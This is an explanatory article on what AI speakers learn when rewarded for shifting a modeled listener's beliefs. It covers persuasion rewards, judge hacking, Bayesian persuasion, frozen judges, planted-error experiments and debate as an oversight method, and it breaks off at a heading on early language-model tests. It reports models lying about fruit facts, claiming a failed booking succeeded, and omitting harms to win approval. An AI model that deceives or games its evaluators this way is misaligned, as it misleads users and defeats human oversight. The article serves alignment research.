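# What AI speakers learn when they are rewarded for changing a modeled listener's beliefs

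## How a listener's change of belief becomes a reward

Language models learn part of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, an outside process gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, the reward comes from a factual check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For others, it depends on how the recipient reacts, as when a developer wants a model to talk a hesitant patient into a treatment, satisfy an AI system that grades its work, or please a customer. The model in training is called the speaker, and the listener is the recipient whose belief, verdict or approval sets the reward.

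Human listeners are slow and expensive, so the listener is often a model too (a modeled listener). Because this model can be wrong, a speaker can earn reward either by informing it or by exploiting its errors. Researchers disagree about which of these the training tends to produce, and about what would make one more likely than the other.

### How reward changes what a speaker says

A language model gives a probability to every reply it might write. During reinforcement learning it writes several replies to the same prompt, each reply receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the adjustment to one line:

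Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of output a in situation s. The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make the output more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the output was. A positive Ψ raises the output's probability and a negative Ψ lowers it. Ψ is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. With that baseline, a reply becomes more likely if its reward is above the others' average. The formula doesn't account for why a reply scored well, so it reinforces a sound argument and a flattering one equally if they have the same score.

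Developers base the score on facts when they can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists correct answers, passed tests and valid proofs among the signals that a computer can check automatically. Many requests have no such check. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, where nobody can look up which is better. In such cases, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer i to answer j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%.

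The reward model then stands in for the raters throughout training, which makes it a modeled listener, even though it never replies. It predicts how a reader would react, so whatever sways readers for bad reasons can also sway the prediction. Lambert describes speakers that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without being more helpful, and others that repeated rare words because these happened to raise the score.

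Developers can also use an existing language model in place of human raters. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse. The bias matters here because a speaker can learn a consistent error, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples.

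When a speaker learns it, the result is reward hacking, which the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Checkable rewards can also be hacked. The survey cites a test of tool use in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and a sibling model with heavy reinforcement learning did so at 13.9%, though this is one comparison within one model family. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the systematic errors of a judge, a listener whose verdict serves as the reward.

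Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward scores better on new examples too, and the problem is what the score measures. A common precaution is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the speaker drifts from its original behaviour. This limits how far the speaker can change to raise its score, but doesn't correct errors in the score.

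### What the speaker earns its reward for

The most direct method is a persuasion reward, which rewards the speaker for moving the listener toward a chosen conclusion, whether or not it is true. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small speaker model against a larger listener model that plays a role such as a reluctant patient or employee with a hidden reason for resisting. The listener is frozen, so it never adapts to the speaker's habits. After each exchange, software asks a temporary copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the speaker has understood the listener's worries, whether the speaker is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. For each question, the software subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averages the three results.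 The speaker's reward is half the change in that average since the previous turn.

Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the listener's final and initial states, regardless of how the speaker brought about the change. The speaker also receives +3 if the listener accepts outright, +1 for a conditional yes, −1 for indecision and −3 for a refusal. A second model's rating of the speaker's strategy is added to these rewards. Neither the belief rewards nor the decision reward depends on whether the speaker told the truth.

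The belief score is only a proxy, even for persuasion. When Liu and colleagues doubled its weight, the speaker moved the listener's answers just as far, but the share of conversations ending in full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%.

Other experiments use simpler versions of the same reward. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the reward depends on the belief that a simulated receiver reports after three rounds, and the receivers follow different rules for revising their beliefs. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a speaker with three billion parameters, trained against other models, became about as persuasive as much larger ones.

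A speaker arguing alone before an AI judge is rewarded when the judge decides in its favour. In consultancy, which researchers have used mainly to test judges, one speaker argues for an answer, the judge may ask questions, and the judge decides after a fixed number of rounds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assign the speaker the wrong answer half the time. They intend this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the speaker chooses which answer to argue for.

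Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a similar relation for training, usually without the questions. In the baseline from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the speaker solves a mathematics problem and a weaker, frozen judge reads the solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the share of favourable votes. The experimenters know the correct answers but keep them out of training and use them only to track how accurate the judge's verdicts are. They count a decline in accuracy as reward hacking.

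A judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to what speakers learn from its rewards. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes comparing a speaker's reward for arguing for the true answer with its reward for arguing for the false one. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the speaker argues for it, and the false answer a probability of 0.6 when the speaker argues for that instead. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, the reward for honesty is higher by log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Lying is still rewarded fairly well, but training acts on the difference between the two rewards.

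Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the speaker chooses to argue. This is an extreme case of a credulous listener, one that takes messages at face value and ignores the speaker's incentive. They found that one 2024 model, when free to choose which answer to defend, argued for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore look highly accurate, even though it would reward the speaker just as much for a lie.

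Debate adds an opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two speakers receive nearly identical instructions but are assigned opposite answers. They argue for several rounds, then the judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives the speakers different jobs. One writes a solution and the other, the critic, attacks it. If six of the judge's eight votes go to the solution, its author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A higher reward for one side means a lower reward for the other, and the judge's votes determine both. Truth affects the rewards only when it helps a speaker win votes, for instance by letting the critic point to a real mistake.

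A simulated user is a model that plays a person talking to the speaker, and its approval is the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had language models play people who wanted advice, sympathy or a flight booking and who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The experimenters trained the speaker on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated speaker, and repeated the cycle. In the booking task, the speaker's booking tool fails and the user cannot see this. The speaker tends to get a thumbs down if it admits the error, but it can get a thumbs up if it says the booking succeeded. The reward depends on how the user feels about the conversation at the time, which may be before any consequences arrive.

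### A false claim and three messages

A small example shows how much the choice of reward matters. Suppose a speaker talks to a listener about a false claim, such as that a certain supplement shortens colds. The listener initially gives the claim a probability of 0.4. The speaker can honestly deny the claim, vaguely support it, or invent a statistic in its favour.

A persuasion reward for promoting the claim is the rise in the listener's probability. An accuracy-scored reward is based on how close the listener's belief is to the truth. One way to compute it is to take the squared difference between the belief and the claim's truth value (0 here, since the claim is false) and reward any reduction. The listener starts at a probability of 0.4, so the starting error is 0.4², or 0.16.

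| Message | Belief afterwards | Persuasion reward | Squared error afterwards | Accuracy-scored reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest denial | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
| Vague support | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Invented statistic | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.64 | −0.48 |

The two rewards rank the messages in opposite orders. A toy speaker with one adjustable setting per message starts by sending each message a third of the time. The average persuasion reward is +0.1; the denial earns 0.3 less than that and the invented statistic 0.3 more. After one training step of size 1 on this reward, the speaker sends the denial about 30% of the time, vague support 33% and the invented statistic 37%. With the accuracy-scored reward, the same step gives 36%, 34% and 30%. Vague support gains slightly here, although it misleads, because it misleads less than the average message. Repeated steps would widen the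 gaps.

Rewarding the toy speaker for the listener's final belief, as a judge's verdict in effect does, would teach it the same thing as rewarding it for the change in belief. The listener starts at 0.4 for all three messages, so subtracting that starting point doesn't affect how their rewards compare.

The size of a belief update, meaning the change in the probability a listener gives to a claim, is a poor sign of deception by itself. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier measure on this ground. That measure would rate the honest denial, which moves the listener by 0.2, as more deceptive than the vague support, which moves the listener by 0.1. The paper's own measure, belief misalignment, is the listener's distance from the truth after the conversation minus the distance before it. For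 the three messages it gives −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4, the same as the persuasion column. So when the chosen conclusion is false, a persuasion reward equals belief misalignment, and the speaker is rewarded for deception as the paper measures it.

If the claim were true, both rewards would favour the invented statistic, which would now earn +0.32 for accuracy. An accuracy-scored reward depends on what the listener ends up believing, and a fabricated figure can lead to a correct belief. It also requires somebody to know the truth, and nobody does in many of the tasks that lead developers to use a listener.

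### Three ways for the reward to rise

A rising reward shows that the speaker affects its listener more strongly, but not how. The speaker may have learned to make better true arguments by finding out what worries the listener and answering with accurate, relevant facts. The speaker that Liu and colleagues trained looks somewhat like this. About 80% of its opening messages contained a question about the listener's concerns, and concrete plans followed. But their count of "evidence" in the messages covers any concrete figure or precedent that supports the speaker's side, so a made-up figure would count too.

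A speaker can also change a listener's beliefs by choosing which truths to tell. Abdulhai and colleagues model a speaker that can state each relevant fact correctly, misstate it or leave it out. A speaker that omits facts but never misstates them would pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check, yet it could still make its listener's beliefs less accurate. Some of the speakers that Williams and colleagues trained learned to omit the drawbacks of a harmful habit the user was considering taking up. People do this too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when humans played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

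The remaining possibility is falsehood or pressure, such as the invented booking confirmation or an appeal that wears the listener down. Pressure need not involve any false statements, so counting lies can miss it. Liu and colleagues mention that they could add a question about felt pressure to their three and use it to penalise manipulation, but none of their reported experiments included one.

These outcomes call for different remedies. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to compare the speaker's statements with the facts, look for what the speaker left out, and check whether the listener's beliefs became more accurate. A reward curve alone doesn't show this, and few experiments include all three checks.

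The most pessimistic of three views is that a speaker trained long enough against a fixed listener will find and exploit that listener's errors. Advocates of debate hold that a capable opponent, rewarded for exposing falsehoods, can make honesty the winning strategy. The third view is that the reward itself is at fault, and that the speaker should be rewarded according to whether the listener ends up right.

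## The view that speakers will learn to exploit a fixed listener

The case for the pessimistic view starts with economic models of how someone with a stake in a decision can influence the person who makes it. In these models, a listener who understands the speaker's habits is hard to exploit. A frozen listener loses this protection because training changes the speaker's habits but not the listener.

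### How far a prosecutor can move a careful judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

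The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, for instance which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the results truthfully. The judge knows which investigation he chose. If he runs none, she acquits everyone, because the 30% chance that a defendant is guilty is below her threshold for conviction. If he runs one that always reveals the truth, she convicts only the guilty 30%.

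He can do better with a less precise investigation. Suppose it always gives an incriminating result for a guilty defendant, and gives one for an innocent defendant with probability x. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after an incriminating result is

P(guilty | incriminating) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The prosecutor wants x to be large, since every innocent defendant with an incriminating result adds a conviction. But if x is too large, the judge's belief drops below 0.5 and she stops convicting. The belief is exactly 0.5 when 0.3 + 0.7x = 0.6, which gives x = 3/7. Incriminating results then turn up in 60% of cases, and the judge convicts in all of them, even though she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent.

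No investigation can lead the judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. Her belief has to be at least 0.5 whenever she convicts, and her beliefs across all cases have to average 0.3. If she convicted in more than 60% of cases, the average would be above 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In general, with a prior probability p and a higher threshold t, the maximum conviction rate is p/t.

The averaging rule follows from the definition of probability. Multiplying the chance of a result by the probability of guilt given that result gives the chance that both occur. Summing this over all results gives the overall chance of guilt, which is the prior. Here the sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of beliefs with this property Bayes plausible. A speaker can therefore make a correct listener more confident in some cases only by making her less confident in others.

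The persuasion reward rises with the listener's belief in the chosen claim. Suppose the listener knows the speaker's policy (how its messages depend on the facts), updates correctly, and initially expects the claims to be true as often as they are. The average persuasion reward is then zero for every policy, honest or not. If the average climbs during training, at least one of these conditions has failed.

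The prosecutor benefits even though he cannot change the judge's average belief, because she must either convict or acquit. Raising her belief from 0.3 to 0.5 changes her verdict, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0 doesn't. She is also right as often as she would be without his investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70% of cases. With it, she correctly convicts the guilty 30% and correctly acquits another 40%, which is again 70%.

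Permission to lie would not help the prosecutor either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the speaker a larger gain against a listener of this kind. If the prosecutor could report anything he liked without penalty, he would call every defendant guilty, and a judge who knew this would ignore him. Game theorists call such unpenalized and unverifiable messages cheap talk. When the messages carry no information, they call it babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, describes babbling as a channel that the agents ignore.

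*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the model to language models in courtroom exchanges and recommendation letters.

### What changes when the judge is frozen

The limit of 60% depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor produces his reports. A credulous judge ignores this and treats any incriminating report as proof of guilt, so a prosecutor who is free to invent reports can file one in every case. The report then carries no information, since it would be the same whatever the facts were. Her average belief in guilt still rises from 0.3 to 1, and she convicts everyone. She is right in 30% of cases, whereas without the reports she would have acquitted everyone and been right in 70%.

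Even a judge that isn't naive can end up in this position. Suppose an AI judge has correctly learned, from many cases in which the prosecutor used the 3/7 investigation, that an incriminating report means a 50% chance of guilt. Developers then freeze the judge and train an AI prosecutor against it, rewarding each conviction and letting the prosecutor write anything. The table compares this frozen judge with one that always knows the prosecutor's current policy.

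| Chance of an incriminating report if innocent | True chance of guilt after such a report | Convictions by the informed judge | Convictions by the frozen judge | Correct verdicts by the frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| 3/7 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 5/7 | 37.5% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

Up to a false-report rate of 3/7, the two judges convict equally often. Beyond that rate, the informed judge stops convicting, so the prosecutor's reward falls to zero. The frozen judge still assigns a 0.5 probability of guilt after each incriminating report, which was correct when it learned that value, so every additional false report produces another conviction. With the frozen judge, the prosecutor's reward rises from 60% to 100% while the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 30%.

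The order of moves explains the difference. In the prosecutor example, the speaker chooses a policy first and the listener responds to it. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, point out that the speaker can exploit the reverse order, where the listener's responses are set first and the speaker chooses the policy that best suits them. Freezing a listener reverses the order throughout training.

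A language model judge can take account of a warning that the speaker is partisan, but it will do so in the same way throughout training, so the speaker can adapt to that too. Some fixed listeners are safe, however. A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof is reliable no matter who wrote the proof, because nobody can write a valid proof of a false theorem. The argument therefore applies to the extent that a listener accepts messages that a speaker could produce just as easily for a false claim.

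### Audiences that are partly credulous

Real audiences contain both kinds of listener. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a speaker who addresses both at once, such as a financial analyst who publishes a forecast and wants investors to value a stock above its true worth. Some investors take the forecast literally. The rest know how the analyst behaves and use that to infer the truth from the forecast.

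Let x be the true value, b the amount by which the analyst wants the market to overvalue the stock, and α the share of credulous investors. If the analyst announces m, the wary investors act on x and the credulous ones on m, so the average response is (1 − α)x + αm. The analyst wants this to equal x + b. Solving for m gives

m = x + b/α

Suppose the stock is worth 100 and the analyst wants the market to act as if it were worth 110. If half the investors are credulous, the analyst forecasts 120. The credulous half believe it, the wary half still arrive at 100, and the average is 110. If only a tenth are credulous, the forecast has to be 200 to produce the same average. As credulous investors become rarer, the analyst exaggerates more, and each credulous investor's belief is further from the truth. The analyst has no reason to exaggerate beyond this, since that would push the market past 110.

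This is quite different from cheap talk with only wary listeners. In the classic model of that case, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, listeners discount what they hear, so their actions are right on average and the speaker's bias mainly causes some information to be lost. When some listeners are credulous, the wary ones can recover the whole truth from the inflated message, but their wariness doesn't protect the others. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason to require financial firms to separate their research from their investment banking, since a firm that can profit from credulous clients may not separate them voluntarily.

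The paper also covers listeners who know that a speaker may mislead them but apply a fixed discount instead of working out what the speaker actually does. This fairly describes a frozen judge with a warning in its instructions. If the credulous half of the investors cut every forecast in half, the analyst announces 240, they believe 120, and the average is again 110. The model implies that if developers add wary judges to a panel and reward the speaker for the panel's average verdict, the speaker will exaggerate more to the others, as long as the wary judges keep decoding the messages correctly.

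The result holds only if the speaker can always announce a higher number. On a scale with an upper limit, the speaker can reveal the truth only up to some threshold below that limit. A judge's probability cannot exceed 1, so a speaker who kept inflating claims would eventually reach that limit, and strong and middling cases would start to sound alike.

### An experiment with planted errors

*Tall Tales* (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023), an early test with language models, examined what speakers learned from two judges with different standards of truth. The speakers answered questions about short passages. Most of the passages came from an existing collection, and the researchers had GPT-4 write additional ones about fruit. They trained both judges from Llama2-7B to say whether an answer was true. One judge learned from correct labels. The other learned from labels that were flipped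 on every fruit question, so it was reliable in general but systematically wrong about fruit.

They then trained speakers of several sizes on the biased judge's assessments. Some learned by reinforcement learning, with the judge's probability that an answer was true as the reward, and others by imitating answers the judge had accepted. Each training set had about 2,600 examples, and the share of fruit questions ranged from 0% to 100%. The test set had about 2,800 new examples, half of them about fruit. They used the unbiased judge's verdicts on these as the measure of truthfulness, and the biased judge's verdicts to show how truthful the speaker would look to an evaluator with the same blind spot.

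When the training data mixed fruit with other topics, the speakers learned to give false answers about fruit in particular. The larger speakers did this more precisely and needed fewer fruit questions to learn it. The biased judge rated GPT-3.5 about equally truthful whether fruit made up 25%, 50% or 75% of its training data, but rated the much smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B far more truthful at 75% than at 25%.

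Speakers trained only on questions about fruit also gave false answers on other topics, where the biased judge preferred the truth. Llama2-7B answered 14.8% of the test questions truthfully and GPT-3.5 answered 13.3%, whereas a speaker that lied only about fruit would have scored around 50%. Showing them two correctly answered questions about other subjects before each test question raised the figures to 47.7% and 26.6%.

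A false answer could mean that training had confused the model, so the researchers changed the passage and compared the answers. When the passage said that apples are low in potassium, the trained GPT-3.5 answered that they are known for being high in it. When the passage said that apples are high in potassium, the model answered that they are not a good source. Since the model contradicted the passage both times, it must have been using the passage, and the researchers count this as lying.

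When the model gave the same answer whatever the passage said, the researchers looked at its choices in a situation where the fact mattered. After answering that bananas are green, GPT-3.5 suggested a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow in a still life. But it suggested an apple to a father whose daughter wanted to paint something yellow, as though it did believe bananas were green. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal and say they did not rigorously test for intent to deceive, which their definition of deception requires.

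A larger experiment tested how models responded to the question "Are you sure?" GPT-3.5 trained without fruit questions tended to correct its false answers and stand by its true ones. After training on fruit questions alone, it tended to stand by its false answers and retract its true ones, although its training had included no follow-up questions. The smaller models answered more or less at random.

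The experiment shows that a speaker can learn what a judge's blind spot covers from the judge's assessments alone. This was easy to learn, however, because the planted error was large, perfectly consistent and confined to one subject, and the false answer was often one word away from the true one. The speakers that learned by imitation didn't have to discover anything, since the researchers gave them the false answers to copy. In later experiments, Williams and colleagues in 2024 and Kenton and colleagues in 2026 trained speakers against simulated users and judges that had no planted errors, only their existing flaws.

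### Whether training finds the errors first

The prosecutor example shows that a speaker can gain reward by exploiting a fixed listener, but not that it will learn to do so. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen messages that the speaker already writes sometimes, and a speaker may improve its honest arguments long before it finds a flaw in the listener.

A toy speaker has one adjustable setting per message. It writes a sound argument 50% of the time, a vague one 49% of the time, and a message that happens to exploit a blind spot in the judge 1% of the time. The judge gives these rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 1, so the average reward is 0.605. In a training step, each setting changes in proportion to the message's probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average. This product is 0.5 × 0.095, or about 0.048, for the sound argument and 0.01 × 0.395, or about 0.004, for the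 exploit. The first step therefore strengthens the sound argument about twelve times as much as the exploit, even though the exploit gets a higher reward.

With unlimited training and exact averages, the speaker would eventually learn the exploit, because it has the highest reward. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, and a rare enough message may never appear in the samples. A penalty for drifting from the speaker's original behaviour slows the process further. So even if a speaker would exploit its listener after enough training, it may not do so in a particular run.

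Defenders of the pessimistic view can answer that a speaker can reach many exploits through small steps rather than a rare leap. It can move from an accurate report to an inflated one by exaggerating a little more each time, and each increase earns more reward. The prosecutor's false reports work this way, since the frozen judge convicts more often as they become more frequent.

Sound arguments can also earn a speaker only so much reward. Once the prosecutor obtains a conviction for every guilty defendant, any further reward has to come from convicting the innocent. And a trick that works on a judge may work for thousands of questions, while a good argument has to fit the question at hand. Experiments with AI judges suggest that a judge's errors generalise more easily than the skills needed to solve the problems. If these points are right, a listener's accuracy might improve early in training,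 while the speaker is still learning to make its case, and then decline.

### Retraining the listener

One reply is that developers can keep retraining the listener on the speaker's latest messages, so that it learns what those messages have come to mean.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the effect with fireflies. An area of forest contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing of interest. At first only mates flash, so a flash guarantees a mate. Then predators evolve the same flash and eat the fireflies that approach. Once the prey have adapted, they correctly believe that a flash comes from a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. But a flash is now less informative than before, and real mates lose credibility along with the predators.

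A listener whose beliefs are correct on average can still be deceived by individual lies. One reader of the essay imagines a population in which 49% of people are good, 49% are evil but truthful, and 2% are evil and lie about it. Someone who claims to be good then has a 49/51, or 96%, chance of being good. A listener who knows these percentages will still trust a liar almost completely, because liars are rare. In the same way, the careful judge convicts innocent people because the prosecutor keeps incriminating results just informative enough to justify a conviction. Retraining would push a speaker to limit its deception, but not necessarily to stop deceiving.

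Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyse a speaker that learns by trial and error while the listener always knows its current policy and responds as well as possible. The speaker observes a number and sends a message, and the listener chooses an action. When both want the action to match the number, the speaker learns to communicate even if its first messages are meaningless. In the version they simulated, with 21 possible numbers, every outcome achieved at least 98% of the benefit of complete honesty.

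It never reached 100% because the speaker sometimes sends random messages in order to learn, which leads the listener to treat every message with some caution. The speaker then learns to exaggerate to offset this caution, even though the speaker and listener have no conflict of interest.

When the speaker wants a higher action than the listener does, learning never settles. In the simulations, the speaker sends one message for all numbers above a threshold. Below the threshold, it keeps switching to the message for the next number up, and the listener adjusts each time. The messages are always inflating but remain highly informative, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's model allows. This is encouraging for retraining, and it supports the claim that a speaker can discover exaggeration in small steps. But the speaker in this model is a table of numbers,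 and the listener knows its policy at every moment, which is knowledge no developer can give an AI judge.

A more realistic listener has to learn from experience. Suppose a judge starts with no record of the prosecutor, learns after each case whether the defendant was guilty, and uses all past cases to estimate what a report means. For 1,000 cases the prosecutor is honest, and the judge convicts the 300 guilty defendants. The prosecutor then files an incriminating report in every case. After n more cases, the judge has seen 300 + n such reports, about 300 + 0.3n of them on guilty people. The guilty share stays at or above 50% until n reaches 750, so the judge convicts 750 people in a row. After that it stops trusting the reports, and guilty defendants go free as well.

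Over all 1,750 cases, the judge convicted 1,050 people, or exactly 60%. The old limit held on average, even though the prosecutor completely controlled the verdict in the last 750 cases. Developers who release the speaker at the end of training would release one like the prosecutor in those last 750 cases.

In other situations even the average can exceed the limit. Lin and Chen construct one with two equally likely states of the world and three possible actions, one of which is a safe option. The speaker tells the truth for the first half of the rounds, then swaps the meanings of its two signals. A listener that relies on its total past record soon stops trusting one signal and chooses the safe option, which benefits the speaker in that state. It keeps trusting the other signal almost to the end. The speaker earns about 1/2 per round on average, while a listener that responded correctly would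 have limited it to 0.

Lin and Chen also identify a kind of learning that prevents this, called no-swap-regret learning. For each signal and action, swap regret measures how much better the listener would have done by choosing a different action in all the rounds where it received that signal and chose that action. A listener has no swap regret if its average loss by this measure shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. Against such a listener, the speaker's average gain can exceed the limit for a fully informed listener only by an amount that also shrinks toward zero, even if the speaker knows exactly how the listener learns. The listener in the example fails this test because, whenever it chose the safe option after the signal it had given up on, it would have done better with the action it was still taking after the other signal.

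Small mistakes, by contrast, do little harm to a listener that adapts to the speaker. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) finds that, under certain conditions, a speaker can gain about as much from a nearly correct listener as from a perfect one. If the careful judge convicted at a 0.45 probability of guilt instead of 0.5, the prosecutor's maximum conviction rate would rise from 60% to 0.3/0.45, or about 67%, compared with 100% under the frozen judge.

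All these results assume that the listener eventually finds out how good its decisions were. The firefly learns whether the flash came from a predator, and the judge in the last example learns who was guilty. A developer who uses a listener because nobody can check the answers has no such feedback for retraining it. If some questions have known answers, the developer can retrain the listener on those, but the speaker may behave differently on the rest.

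## The view that an opponent makes honesty the winning strategy

Retraining a judge requires known answers, which developers often lack. Advocates of debate would train an opponent instead. The judge can stay as it is, because whenever one speaker finds a new way to mislead it, the other earns reward by exposing the trick.

### A game that rewards exposing lies

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. In this zero-sum game, two speakers each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which speaker gave the most useful true information. Both speakers can be copies of the same model, so that neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to refute. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

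Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The first speaker proposes Alaska, and the second proposes Bali because it is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, and she doesn't need a list of every consideration, because each speaker picks the objection most likely to win. A speaker who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through has conceded that Alaska was wrong and should lose.

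The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test by experiment. In a simple model, a speaker gives either a true or a false answer, and an opponent attacks it. The attack convinces the judge with probability f if the answer is true and d if it is false, so the speaker wins with probability 1 − f by telling the truth and 1 − d by lying. Honesty is therefore the better strategy whenever d is greater than f, even if the judge makes many mistakes. For example, if f is 0.2 and d is 0.7, an honest speaker wins 80% of the time and a lying one 30%.

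This model assumes that speakers choose their own answers, as they do in the 2018 game, where both may defend the same one. A speaker that has to defend a false answer has no honest option, so the reward trains it to lie as well as it can. Experimenters often assign the answers anyway to make sure the judge has lies to catch.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both speakers when both are honest. But nobody can specify in advance what counts as honest, so the speakers could collude on lies that fit together.

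### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues use it to estimate how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a fast, reliable program and give the speakers unlimited computing power.

On its own, this judge can answer only questions it can solve quickly (the class P). With one speaker, it can also answer questions for which there is evidence it can check quickly (NP). For example, finding the factors of a huge number may take far too long, but if a speaker supplies them, the judge only has to multiply. With two speakers, it can answer any question a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation would take (PSPACE). These include who wins from a given position in a board game of limited length, and how many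 objects of some kind an enormous collection contains.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose a speaker claims there are seven. The rules require it to give a count for each half of the range, and it says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The opponent disputes the second count. The speaker then splits that range, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the opponent disputes the second count again. Two more splits leave a single number, 15, which the speaker has to call prime. The judge checks that 15 is divisible by 3, so the speaker loses.

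A false total requires a false count in at least one half, so repeated division can trace the lie to a single number. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 divisions are enough, and the judge still only adds pairs of numbers and tests one number at the end. But the opponent has to know which half contains the false count, which it always does if it has unlimited computing power.

### What the judge has to get right

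Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because people aren't reliable programs and real models have limited computing power. For the results to apply to a human judge, she would have to give up a false belief when a speaker refutes it, although people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. She would also have to check individual steps of an argument about unfamiliar concepts, and treat one refuted point as decisive even if she found another of the same speaker's points more persuasive.

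Some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that follows one line of argument may weigh them badly. For other questions, the right answer is that nobody knows, so the judge has to reward speakers for admitting ignorance, but only when they can justify it. The judge's opinion should also settle by the end of the debate. If every new statement still changes her mind, the debate was too short or isn't working.

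For honesty to win, the speakers must also be able to show the judge the facts in dispute. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Training must also remain stable, because two honest speakers might lose the ability to expose lies once they no longer encounter any, and lying would then become a winning strategy again.

The judge in the 2018 experiment was a frozen image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two speakers saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest speaker won on 88.9% of the images, even though the experimenters counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. A search program chose the pixels by trying thousands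 of continuations against the judge, so the liar had ample opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules allowed speakers to reveal only lit pixels, so an honest speaker couldn't show the dark gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. The opponent could correct the judge's errors only when it could show the relevant evidence.

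### Early tests with language models

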